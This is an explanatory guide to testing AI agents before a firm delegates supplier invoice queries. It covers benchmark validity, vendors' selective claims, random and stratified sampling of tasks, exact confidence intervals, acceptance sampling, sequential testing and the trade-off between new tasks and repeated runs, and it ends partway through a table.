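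Epoch AI asks whether a person who does the job would use the result, which is much closer to what a buyer needs to know than which of two documents someone prefers. But the evidence is thin. Even if the three tasks were a random sample, an agent that could do 63% of the job's tasks would fail all three about 5% of the time, so the result rules out very little. The sample was not random, because the researcher chose tasks that seemed relatively difficult. The same researcher ran the agents and judged the work, knowing that an AI had done it, and put only limited effort into getting better results.

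The trial is also out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several rounds of replacements for the models it used. The researcher expected rapid progress and gave agents a 50% chance of managing each task by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. The method is still useful, and any employee could repeat it on a new agent in an afternoon, preferably with more tasks and a colleague to judge the results.

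### One success or sixteen

Most benchmarks report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A firm that delegates 12,000 queries needs the agent to succeed nearly every time, including on slight variations of queries it has already handled. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between single-attempt and consistent success for 18 models in November 2026. They wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and added three close variants of each. They keep about 80% of the 544 prompts private to limit leaks.

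Each model answered every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues used the number of correct answers to calculate the chance that four randomly chosen answers to the same prompt would all be right. They then multiplied the results for the four related prompts to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Gaps between models also widened, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 when all 16 answers had to be right.

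The stricter scores would be even lower if errors fell at random. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 2.2% of single tries. If each try had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, the model would get through 16 attempts without an error about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors clustered on a few prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. If an agent always fails on a recognizable kind of query, a buyer can keep those queries for its staff, but this won't help with queries that the agent gets right only some of the time.

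The reasoning effort setting, which controls how long a model works before answering, also made a large difference. The published rankings use each model's highest setting. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the stricter measure fell from 67.6% to 35.3%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A company that lowers the effort to save money may get a much less consistent system than the one ranked.

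These figures don't transfer directly to agents, since the models answered in one turn and had no tools. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one of their trial models had failed, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy questions. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the makers had kept only those that at least three of four volunteers could solve. Nobody measured how consistent the volunteers were. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, while 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. For a firm whose suppliers send scanned invoices, that finding is more useful than the overall score.

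### Whether scores predict anything

Faults in a benchmark would matter less if its scores still predicted how well a system does elsewhere. Patel and colleagues propose to check this by ranking a group of agents on one set of tasks, ranking them again on new tasks, and calculating the correlation between the two rankings, which they call predictive validity. The new tasks could be held back from the same benchmark, come from another part of the field (such as hydraulic pumps if the first set covered chillers), or be reworded versions of the old ones. They also suggest scoring each agent by its average result minus penalties for an unstable rank and for uneven results across tasks.

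Patel and colleagues argue for a method, but they ran no new experiments and have not yet settled the formula or the size of the penalties. They rely on other results, chiefly the maintenance competition, where public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams in planning and −0.13 among 13 teams in execution. With so few teams, the plausible range for the execution figure is −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues call that figure only suggestive. Another analysis they cite found correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between agents' rankings on six benchmarks. Even if they completed their study, its outcome would be performance on more benchmark tasks, whereas a buyer wants to predict failures on live work.

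In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 openly available models on four well-known common-sense benchmarks and on revised versions of each that correct known faults. They compared the scores with the models' performance on eight other tasks that seem to need common sense, such as recognizing sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. The scores clearly predicted performance on two of the eight tasks, which involved false beliefs and the physical plausibility of short stories, but were weaker or inconsistent predictors for the rest. On average, a model's rank shifted by six places between a benchmark and a task, and typically only about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task.

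Repairing the benchmarks did not make them better predictors. Most revised versions ranked the models much as the originals had, and where the ranking changed, the predictions got worse. Scores on the original WinoGrande test had a correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task, compared with 0.35 for the paraphrased WinoGrande. Cleaner questions are still worth having, but they don't necessarily make a score more relevant to a buyer's own work.

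The study has clear limits for anyone buying an agent. The models were small by current standards, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and they chose among fixed answers without using tools. All eight tasks were also tests rather than real work, and some had fewer than 100 questions. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for a model's size, its family and its scores on unrelated benchmarks, none of the correlations was statistically significant, but 23 models are too few to settle whether any correlation remains.

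### Vendors' claims

Vendors also choose which scores to show. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 opens with a table of nine benchmarks. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* points out that several rows have no figures for some rivals, and that one test is OpenAI's own and compares GPT-5.5 only with OpenAI's previous model. The opening table includes a web-browsing test on which Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5, but it omits SWE-Bench Pro, a software test on which Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Those scores appear in a fuller table further down.

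In 2025 OpenAI reported that leading models could complete GDPval's tasks roughly a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) notes that the comparison counts the model's running time and fees but not the work people would still have to do. If an expert needs seven hours for a task and an hour to check the AI's version, the AI can cut the expert's time by a factor of seven at most, even if it never makes a mistake.

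An independent test can also contradict part of a broad claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as a leader in professional work, among other fields. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis found that the model tied for first place on an overall index and improved on its predecessor in long office projects. On a test built from GDPval's tasks, however, it scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. The new model also took 24 turns per task, compared with its predecessor's 45. A firm that upgraded because of the announcement might have got slightly worse documents.

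This finding came from a testing firm, as did the evaluation of legal research tools that Reynolds describes. Such cases show that a vendor's claim can fail under outside scrutiny, but not how often claims fail once buyers are using the product. Only buyers' records could establish that.

### What benchmarks are good for

Despite these faults, benchmark scores are far from random. Gevers and Daelemans found that the four original common-sense tests had an average correlation of about 0.92 with one another, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. The scores reflect something general, though it doesn't predict performance on every task.

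Agents' rankings are also easier to predict than their scores when conditions change. Ndzomga analyzed results from eight agent benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, to test whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks could replace the full set. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, predicted and actual rankings had correlations between 0.90 and 0.96, even for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds or from a later period. Predicted scores explained 90% of the variation between agents under easy conditions but only 65% when the scaffold was new.

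That result can be reconciled with the −0.13 from the maintenance competition, because Ndzomga's rankings cover agents from weak to strong and compare tasks within one benchmark, while the competition compared 13 teams on tasks they hadn't seen. Rankings are most trustworthy where the gaps are wide, and the gaps have almost closed near the top. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four companies' best models stood within 25 Elo points of one another in March 2026 in a ranking based on people's votes. On a later ranking by Artificial Analysis that uses GDPval's public tasks, the top three models scored 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points, so their order is no reason to prefer one to another.

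The other argument for benchmarks is that they save money and staff time. In Ndzomga's data, the median cost of running one agent once through the 50 τ-bench airline tasks was $22, and through 50 software tasks it was $163. A buyer can read the published results for free. The invoice firm's own test will take up the time of staff who know the ledger, but benchmarks can reduce the number of agents they have to mark. In Kelly and colleagues' results, the models' scores on the strictest measure ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, a gap too wide to be due to chance in which questions were asked. The firm could reasonably use scores like these to drop the weakest of a dozen products, keep three or four with similar scores, and choose among them with its own queries.

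## Choosing tasks that represent the job

A test on the invoice firm's own queries is good evidence only if those queries resemble the ones the agent will receive later. Similarly, the US government's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* allow an employer to justify a hiring test by its content to the extent that the test is "a representative sample of the content of the job." A handful of queries that a clerk has open won't be representative, so the firm has to start by finding out what the job contains.

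### Analyzing the job

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, asks employers to review information about a job before they study whether a test predicts performance in it (EEOC, 2000). For an agent, the review should establish which kinds of case arrive, how often, and what a mistake costs. The accounts department can count each kind of query in last year's emails, but it has to ask its staff about the costs. The firm may pay an invoice twice if the agent overlooks a duplicate, and it could concede money it doesn't owe if the agent writes a careless sentence in a contract dispute.

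A clerk must be able to recognize each type of query when it arrives. "Queries that went wrong" would be a useless category because the firm couldn't identify them among new queries, either to count them or to send them to a person.

### Building the task pool

The task pool is the list of all the cases the firm will sample from. Here it would consist of archived queries, each with the attachments and records the clerk had at the time. Several emails about the same invoice should count as one task, or the suppliers who write most often will be overrepresented.

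Recent cases are usually safer than old ones. An old dispute may concern a contract the firm has since rewritten, and the vendor may already have seen older queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this. At OpenAI, the researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved in various ways. They then compared these rates with the model's actual behavior after release. Predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat also had different users, so its age may not explain the whole gap.

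A pool can be too recent, though. The last three months may not include the end of the financial year, when suppliers ask different questions. Contract disputes can also stay open for months, so if the firm takes only recent, settled ones, it will favor the easy ones. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the share of each type of task from a full year and draw the tasks from the latest period in which nearly all cases are closed.

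Even a complete archive leaves out some of the work. When a supplier asks to change its bank details, the archive may contain the request and the reply but not the phone call in which a clerk confirmed the new account. A task built from those emails alone would omit the most important step. Other cases never reach the records because the supplier telephoned, or because a clerk recognized a fraudulent email and deleted it. The firm can recover some of this by having clerks keep a log for a week or two. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents, recommends using incident reports and experts' lists of risks as well as logs, so that a test covers rare, serious failures along with everyday work. It also recommends combining difficulties in one task. For example, the accounts department might write a contract dispute whose last paragraph asks for payment to a new account.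 Invented cases like this can expose failures, but nobody knows how often they would occur in real work, so the firm should leave their results out of its estimated failure rate.

The firm also needs to remove personal data before it turns emails into tasks. Supplier queries contain names and phone numbers, and those from sole traders may include a home address and personal bank details. Privacy law may restrict using these details for anything except paying the invoice. Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying information before using any conversation, and published only aggregate results.

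Invoice queries need more care to anonymize, because the agent has to match details across documents. If the firm gives a supplier a false name, it must use the same one in the email, the invoice and the ledger. It must also preserve signs of fraud, such as a sender's address that differs from the real supplier's by one letter. A tool that blanks out all email addresses would make that fraud impossible to detect.

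Another problem is that discarding whatever is hard to clean makes the sample less representative of the job. Williams and colleagues left out all traffic from business customers and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. They warn that their estimates best represent the conversations that remained. If the invoice firm leaves out scanned documents, it will learn little about how well the agent reads them.

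### Drawing at random

The firm next divides the pool into strata, or types of case to sample separately, and can use the five types of query for this. It then numbers the cases in each stratum and uses a spreadsheet to choose among them at random. It should finalize the list before the draw and not swap an awkward case for a neater one. If a case turns out to be unusable, the firm should replace it with the case matching the next random number and note the reason.

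Asking experienced staff to choose good examples is quicker but rarely produces a neutral selection. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers. Its 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described being "heavily biased" in choosing and avoiding work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Random assignment could not correct this bias because the developers had already chosen which tasks to submit. METR estimated a speedup of 18% for developers who had also taken part in its earlier study and 4% for new recruits, but considers both figures unreliable and probably too low.

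A participant in the earlier study reports a different habit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, submitting neatly packaged tasks and leaving out large, open-ended ones. An accounts clerk asked for 60 typical queries might do the same, or might pick the disasters everyone in the office remembers. The firm would not know whether the agent's score was too high or too low. Running the agent on the same queries again wouldn't help. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

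Williams and colleagues compared random and deliberate selection. The deliberate selection was OpenAI's existing set of prompts that had led earlier models to produce disallowed content. When a type of content became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent after a release, these prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for a uniform random sample of conversations. The random sample had less of an advantage where little had changed. For the one release where the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcome, assuming that the new model would produce disallowed content as often as the old one worked about as well overall as using the random sample.

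### The invoice firm's sample

Suppose the firm can mark 60 tasks. If it draws them in proportion to each type's share of the work, it will have 30 price or status checks, 15 missing purchase orders, 9 duplicates or credit notes, about 5 contract disputes and about 1 change of bank details. With only one bank-details task, its estimate of the agent's success rate on that type could only be 0% or 100%. If it draws the 60 tasks at random from the whole pool, without strata, there is a 30% chance that none will be about bank details.

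The invoice firm can avoid this by choosing how many tasks to sample from each stratum. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, did this to select agents' work on which people would check an automatic judge's scores. It drew 240 pieces of work from a fixed list of 1,440. Within each group of tasks, it took at least two pieces from every band of scores and allocated the rest in proportion to the size of the bands. The invoice firm takes more disputes and bank-detail requests than their share of the work would suggest, and fewer price checks, because price checks are all rather alike.

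| Type of query | Share of work | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Share × success rate | Estimated failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price or status check | 50% | 20 | 19 | 95.0% | 47.5% | 300 |
| Missing purchase order | 25% | 15 | 14 | 93.3% | 23.3% | 200 |
| Duplicate or credit note | 15% | 10 | 9 | 90.0% | 13.5% | 180 |
| Contract dispute | 8% | 10 | 6 | 60.0% | 4.8% | 384 |
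| Change of bank details | 2% | 5 | 3 | 60.0% | 1.2% | 96 |
| All queries | 100% | 60 | 51 | 85.0% (raw) | 90.3% (weighted) | 1,160 |

The agent succeeded on 51 of the 60 tasks, a raw success rate of 85%. However, disputes and bank details are overrepresented, making up a quarter of the sample but only a tenth of the firm's queries. To correct for this, the firm multiplies each stratum's success rate by its share of the work and adds up the results. The estimate is the sum of W × s/n over all the strata, where W is the share, s the number of successes and n the number of tasks. It comes to 90.3%, with a wide margin of error because there are so few tasks. The weighted rate implies 1,160 failures a year, compared with 1,800 for the raw rate.

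Disputes account for a third of the expected failures but only 8% of the work. The weighted figure doesn't show this, and it is even less sensitive to the bank-detail requests. One more failed price check would lower it by 2.5 percentage points, because each price check in the sample represents 300 queries a year. Each bank-detail task represents only 48, so one more failed bank-detail task would lower it by 0.4 points. If the agent had failed all five bank-detail tasks, the estimate would still have been 89.1%. The firm therefore has to look at each stratum separately, and at the two bank-detail failures individually.

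### Estimating the failure rate and finding failures

The sample of 60 is meant to estimate how often the agent fails. If the firm mainly wanted to discover how the agent fails before its suppliers did, it would do better to look for cases that seem difficult. A November 2026 study from Delft University of Technology measured how much these two aims conflict.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared fourteen methods of choosing a subset of tasks from ten agent benchmarks. Seven cover programming, computer terminals or reproducing research, and the other three cover customer service, web browsing and general assistance. The researchers used published results for between 12 and 101 agents per benchmark rather than running agents themselves. They used each method to select 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks, then compared the agents' success rate on those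 tasks with their success rate on the full benchmark. They also counted the failures among the selected tasks.

One strategy chose tasks at random, seven came from methods for testing ordinary software, and six tried to estimate how hard each task was. None used any agent's past results. Category Partition, the most successful of the software-testing methods, sorted tasks by features such as subject, length and whether the text contained an error message. It then cycled through the categories, taking the longest remaining task from each. The difficulty strategy that found the most failures on most benchmarks had a language model rate every task from 1 to 4 on five factors, then took the tasks with the highest combined ratings. For a programming task, the factors included how hard it would be to locate the fault and how much code the agent would have to change.

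The table gives median results for four of the benchmarks when each strategy selected 20% of the tasks. Errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark (tasks selected) | Random: error | Random: failures | Category: error | Category: failures | AI-rated hardest: error | AI-rated hardest: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (100) | 3.3 | 27.4 | 1.8 | 29.0 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
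| Online-Mind2Web, web browsing (48) | 4.8 | 30.3 | 1.7 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 |
| USACO, programming contests (62) | 4.2 | 37.2 | 13.8 | 46.0 | 29.3 | 53.0 |
| τ-bench, airline customer service (10) | 10.8 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Category Partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, and its overall advantage over random choice was statistically significant. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of the tasks that the AI judge rated hardest exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. Treating 53% as the agent's overall failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about two. All six strategies that chose tasks by difficulty were significantly better than random choice at finding failures but significantly worse at estimating success.

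Testing an agent on a subset of tasks can save a lot of money. Running GPT 5.2 Codex on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost $225, while the 100 that Category Partition selected cost $47. The success rate on the smaller set was 72%, which was 0.8 points below the full result, compared with a median error of 1.8 points for the 13 agents on this benchmark. Randomly chosen tasks cost about the same to run, at $45. The tasks that the AI judge rated hardest cost $80, because agents work longer on difficult problems. Rating all 500 tasks added about $8, but a tester can reuse the ratings for other agents.

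The invoice firm could cover every category, as Category Partition does, but it should not copy the method exactly. Category Partition divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories, 30 of which contain a single task. To choose 100 tasks, it takes one from every category and a second from 11 of them. The five largest categories hold 35% of the benchmark but can supply at most 10% of the sample. This did little harm on SWE-bench Verified. On the programming contests, however, the failure rate was 74% on the tasks it chose and 60% on tasks chosen at random, so it was evidently selecting harder problems. Random draws within each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of the work, avoid both favoring long tasks and giving tiny categories too much influence.

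Comparing categories can show where an agent fails more often. Asgari and colleagues looked at Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results on one group of tasks from Django, a popular web framework. The model failed on 9 of the 59 shortest tasks and 7 of the 14 longest. The accounts department might find a similar difference between queries with one attachment and queries with ten, in which case it would make sense to split a stratum by number of attachments.

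The study tested only whether these strategies can select a small part of a benchmark that reproduces the score on the whole, so their accuracy in predicting results at work is unknown. A sample can reproduce that score perfectly and still repeat the benchmark's faults, such as the lenient grading of τ-bench's airline tasks. That benchmark is also the closest of the ten to the invoice firm's work. With only ten of its tasks selected, the estimates from all three methods in the table differed from the score on the whole benchmark by more than ten points.

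A buyer choosing among several agents also wants to rank them, and a task that every agent passes doesn't help with that. Ndzomga found that the best tasks for ranking were those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, and that using only those tasks cut the number required by 44% to 70%. But when Asgari and colleagues adapted the idea to estimate success rates on SWE-bench Verified, the median error was 12.6 points, almost four times the error from choosing tasks at random. The method also depends on results from earlier agents, which a firm testing agents for the first time doesn't have.

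The invoice firm should therefore keep two sets of tasks, the 60 random ones to estimate the failure rate and a separate set of the hardest cases to look for serious failures. Combining them would spoil the estimate. Weighting can correct for the extra bank-detail tasks among the 60, because every case in the pool had a known chance of selection, but not for a set of the hardest cases, because the easier ones had no chance of being selected. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues likewise suggest oversampling the conversations where trouble is likely and then adjusting for the oversampling. Without that, they note, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test of 1 million.

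### Keeping the tasks from the vendor

A vendor that knows the test queries can tune the agent to them, as developers can with a public benchmark. To prevent this, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells US federal agencies in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025) to use their own data when they independently evaluate an AI system. The data should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it.

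Keeping test queries secret is difficult when the agent runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor may be able to read every query the firm submits. OMB asks agencies to consider setting up a test environment on their own networks. A firm that can't do this can still keep the correct answers and marking rules to itself, and treat a query as no longer secret once the agent has processed it. It could draw 120 queries, use 60, and keep the other 60 secret for a later test. If the vendor needs examples to configure the agent, the firm should remove them from the pool before drawing the sample.

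The contract can limit what the vendor does with the queries, though a private firm has to negotiate such limits itself. OMB requires federal agencies' contracts to permanently bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercially available AI without explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep such data only when the contract's purposes reasonably require it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes similar terms that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, issued in the autumn of 2026. Under these terms, companies that provide hosting or technical support may see government data "only to the extent necessary" for the contract, and the government may run its own automated assessments of the model.

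Some supply contracts may also forbid the firm to show its prices to third parties, and sending one to the vendor's agent could breach it, even in a test. The firm can ask the supplier for permission, or write a similar contract with different parties and prices. If it leaves disputes over these contracts out of the test, the agent's 60% success rate applies only to the other disputes, and the firm has no evidence to support delegating the confidential ones.

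## How many tasks and repeated runs are needed

The invoice firm estimated a failure rate of 9.7% from its 60 tasks. Another 60 tasks from the same pool would probably have given a different figure, and a second run of the same tasks might have too. How many tasks and runs the firm needs depends on how much variation it can tolerate. The calculation is easiest for a test with no failures.

### A test without failures

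Suppose the firm draws 30 price checks at random, runs the agent once on each, and finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tasks is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails on 5% of price checks would still pass all 30 about 21% of the time, so the firm can't rule out a failure rate of 5%. It can rule out 20%, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 30 only about once in 800 such tests.

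By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate at which such a good result would occur less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 30 tasks the bound is 9.5%, or 570 failures among the firm's 6,000 price checks a year. Peh and colleagues give a shortcut, 3/n, which is close enough for most purposes once n is above about 30. They calculate that the bound is still 45% after five clean runs.

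The same formula shows how many tasks the firm needs. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 tasks without a failure, and ruling out 1% takes 299. If the agent does fail on a task or two, the firm needs more:

| Failures found | Tasks needed to rule out 10% | To rule out 5% | To rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A firm that always calculates its bounds this way will set them too low in at most 5% of tests. The chance that a particular agent is below its bound also depends on what the firm knew about the agent beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

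For the most dangerous queries, no realistic sample is large enough. If the firm tested the agent on all 240 of last year's requests to change bank details and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 1.2%, or about three mishandled requests a year. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that, more generally, sampling can't put a ceiling on the expected harm if an event too rare to show up in any sample can cause unlimited harm. The loss from a fraudulent account change is limited, but it may be large enough that the firm should rely on a safeguard outside the agent, such as a phone call by a clerk.

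The calculation also assumes that the firm drew each task independently. If it had saved effort by choosing 15 suppliers and taking four queries from each, it would have learned less, because an agent that misreads a supplier's invoice format once will probably misread it again. With a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same supplier, the 60 queries would provide about as much information as 32 independent ones.

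### Why the usual margin of error misleads

When a test produces failures, the firm needs a range for the true failure rate. The usual method is to go 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, p, where the standard error for n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few tasks or the rate is near zero. The agent failed 1 of the firm's 20 price checks, and the method gives a range of −4.6% to 14.6%. If the agent had passed all 20, the range would have been 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that it never fails.

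*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the method on 80,000 simulated sets of test results, each with between 3 and 100 questions, from models whose true success rates were set in advance. Even with 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions.

An exact interval avoids the approximation by using the probability of each possible count. It includes every failure rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and at least a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. For 1 failure in 20, it runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected approximation that gives 0.9% to 23.6% here. Free statistical software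 can calculate all three. For a risky type of query, a firm may reasonably prefer the exact interval because it errs on the side of caution.

The exact intervals for the invoice firm's five strata are very wide:

| Type of query | Failures | Observed failure rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or status check | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Missing purchase order | 1 of 15 | 6.7% | 0.2% to 31.9% |
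| Duplicate or credit note | 1 of 10 | 10.0% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| Contract dispute | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 12.2% to 73.8% |
| Change of bank details | 2 of 5 | 40.0% | 5.3% to 85.3% |

The weighted estimate for the whole job is more precise because it uses all 60 tasks. To find its standard error, the firm takes p(1 − p)/n for each stratum, multiplies it by the square of the stratum's share of the work, adds up the results and takes the square root. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the failure rate of 9.7% has a rough 95% range of 3% to 17%, or about 340 to 2,000 failures a year.

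Including extra disputes and bank-detail requests in the sample did not reduce overall precision. At the same stratum failure rates, 60 tasks drawn in proportion to the work would have had a standard error of 3.6 points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

The standard error of 3.5 points may be misleading because the strata are small. Price checks contribute almost half of the total variance. If the agent had passed all 20, their contribution would have been zero and the standard error would have dropped to 2.5 points, even though 20 passes can't rule out a 13% failure rate on price checks. The firm should treat the weighted range as a rough guide and use the exact intervals when it decides about a single type of query.

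### Acceptance sampling

The 59-task test protects the firm from bad agents but would often reject good ones. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of completing all 59 tasks without a failure. Factories have long had the same problem with deliveries of parts when inspecting every part would cost too much or destroy the goods. They use acceptance sampling, which became common during the Second World War.

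A plan of this kind has two numbers, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains. One is the number of items to inspect, and the other is the largest number of defective items with which the buyer will still accept the delivery. Together they determine the plan's operating characteristic curve, which gives the probability of acceptance at each true rate of defects. If the invoice firm decides to accept an agent with two or fewer failures in 50 randomly drawn tasks, it can calculate that probability from the binomial distribution:

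| True failure rate | Accepted at 0 failures in 50 | Accepted at 2 or fewer in 50 | Accepted at 4 or fewer in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 92% | 95% |
| 5% | 8% | 54% | 44% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 11% | 2% |

*Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes how to choose a plan. The buyer sets a failure rate it would gladly accept, a higher rate it wants to reject, and the risk of error it will tolerate at each. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good delivery, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. If the invoice firm would gladly accept a 2% failure rate but wants to reject 10%, a limit of two failures in 50 gives a producer's risk of 8% and a consumer's risk of 11%. How much failure to tolerate is a business decision that depends on what the errors cost.

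At a 5% failure rate, the decision is little better than a coin toss. Allowing four failures in 100 cuts the consumer's risk at a 10% failure rate by four fifths, but an agent that fails 5% of the time still has a 44% chance of acceptance. Every plan has a range of failure rates in which luck largely decides the result, and a larger sample narrows that range but doesn't eliminate it. The table applies only to a random sample of the whole pool or of one stratum. A count of failures from the firm's 60 tasks would be too high, because the sample contains extra disputes.

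### Stopping early

A clerk who finds six failures in the first ten tasks has little reason to mark the other forty. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, which involves checking the evidence after every item and stopping once it is strong enough to decide. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, lists it among the standard types of plan. After each item, the inspector accepts the delivery, rejects it or takes another item.

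Suppose the firm wants a 90% chance of accepting an agent that fails on 2% of tasks and a 90% chance of rejecting one that fails on 10%. After each task, it divides the probability of the results so far under a 10% failure rate by their probability under a 2% rate. It stops and rejects the agent if this ratio reaches 9, or stops and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/9. Each failure multiplies the ratio by five, and each success reduces it by about 8%.

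The firm would accept the agent after 26 tasks without a failure, or after 46 with one. It would reject the agent on a second failure within the first 13 tasks or a third within the first 33. A fixed test with the same risks takes 52 tasks and allows two failures. The sequential test takes an average of about 37 tasks for an agent that fails 2% of tasks and about 27 for one that fails 10%. But it can run longer than the fixed test, since the firm would accept an agent with two failures only after 66 tasks. The firm must draw the queries in random order, or a run of easy price checks could end the test before the agent has handled a dispute.

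The firm can't run a fixed test and keep going until it likes the result. Suppose it requires 59 tasks in a row without a failure and, whenever the agent fails, starts again with a new set. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% has a 5% chance of passing one such test but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* warns that bounds for a fixed sample size are not generally valid when the results determine when to stop.

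*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, distinguishes a rejected update from an inconclusive one, where the evidence shows neither that the update is good enough nor that it is worse. In both cases the old version stays in place. The tester may collect more evidence only if the original plan provided for it or the method allows for repeated looks at the data. The invoice firm could likewise decide in advance that its clerks will keep the work if the test is inconclusive, and how many more tasks, if any, it will sample.

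### New tasks or repeated runs

So far the agent has attempted each task once. Running it again on the same tasks would take little extra preparation, because the firm has already cleaned up the documents and worked out the right answers. Whether repeat runs help depends on what makes the results vary.

Some queries are harder than others, so the agent's chance of success differs between tasks. Call the variance of those chances σ_b², for "between". The agent's results on a single task also vary from run to run, with an average variance of σ_w², for "within". If the firm tests n tasks with T runs each, the variance of its estimated failure rate is

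Var = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT).

Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second term is the same however the firm divides them, and the first term is smallest when every run is on a new task.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how much agents' results vary between tasks and between repeated runs of the same task. They used GAIA, a test of general assistants with 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents. In most cases they ran each model 64 times on every question. They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. It is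 1 if the agent always gets the same result on the same task, and 0 if every task has the same chance of success.

On GAIA, the correlation, which is the share of variance due to differences between tasks, ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight models. Differences between tasks usually accounted for more than half of the variance, but variation between runs was never negligible.

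The invoice firm can use these figures to see how extra tasks and runs would affect the precision of a 9.7% failure rate. The standard errors below are in percentage points and, for simplicity, ignore the strata.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error if the correlation is 0.7 | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
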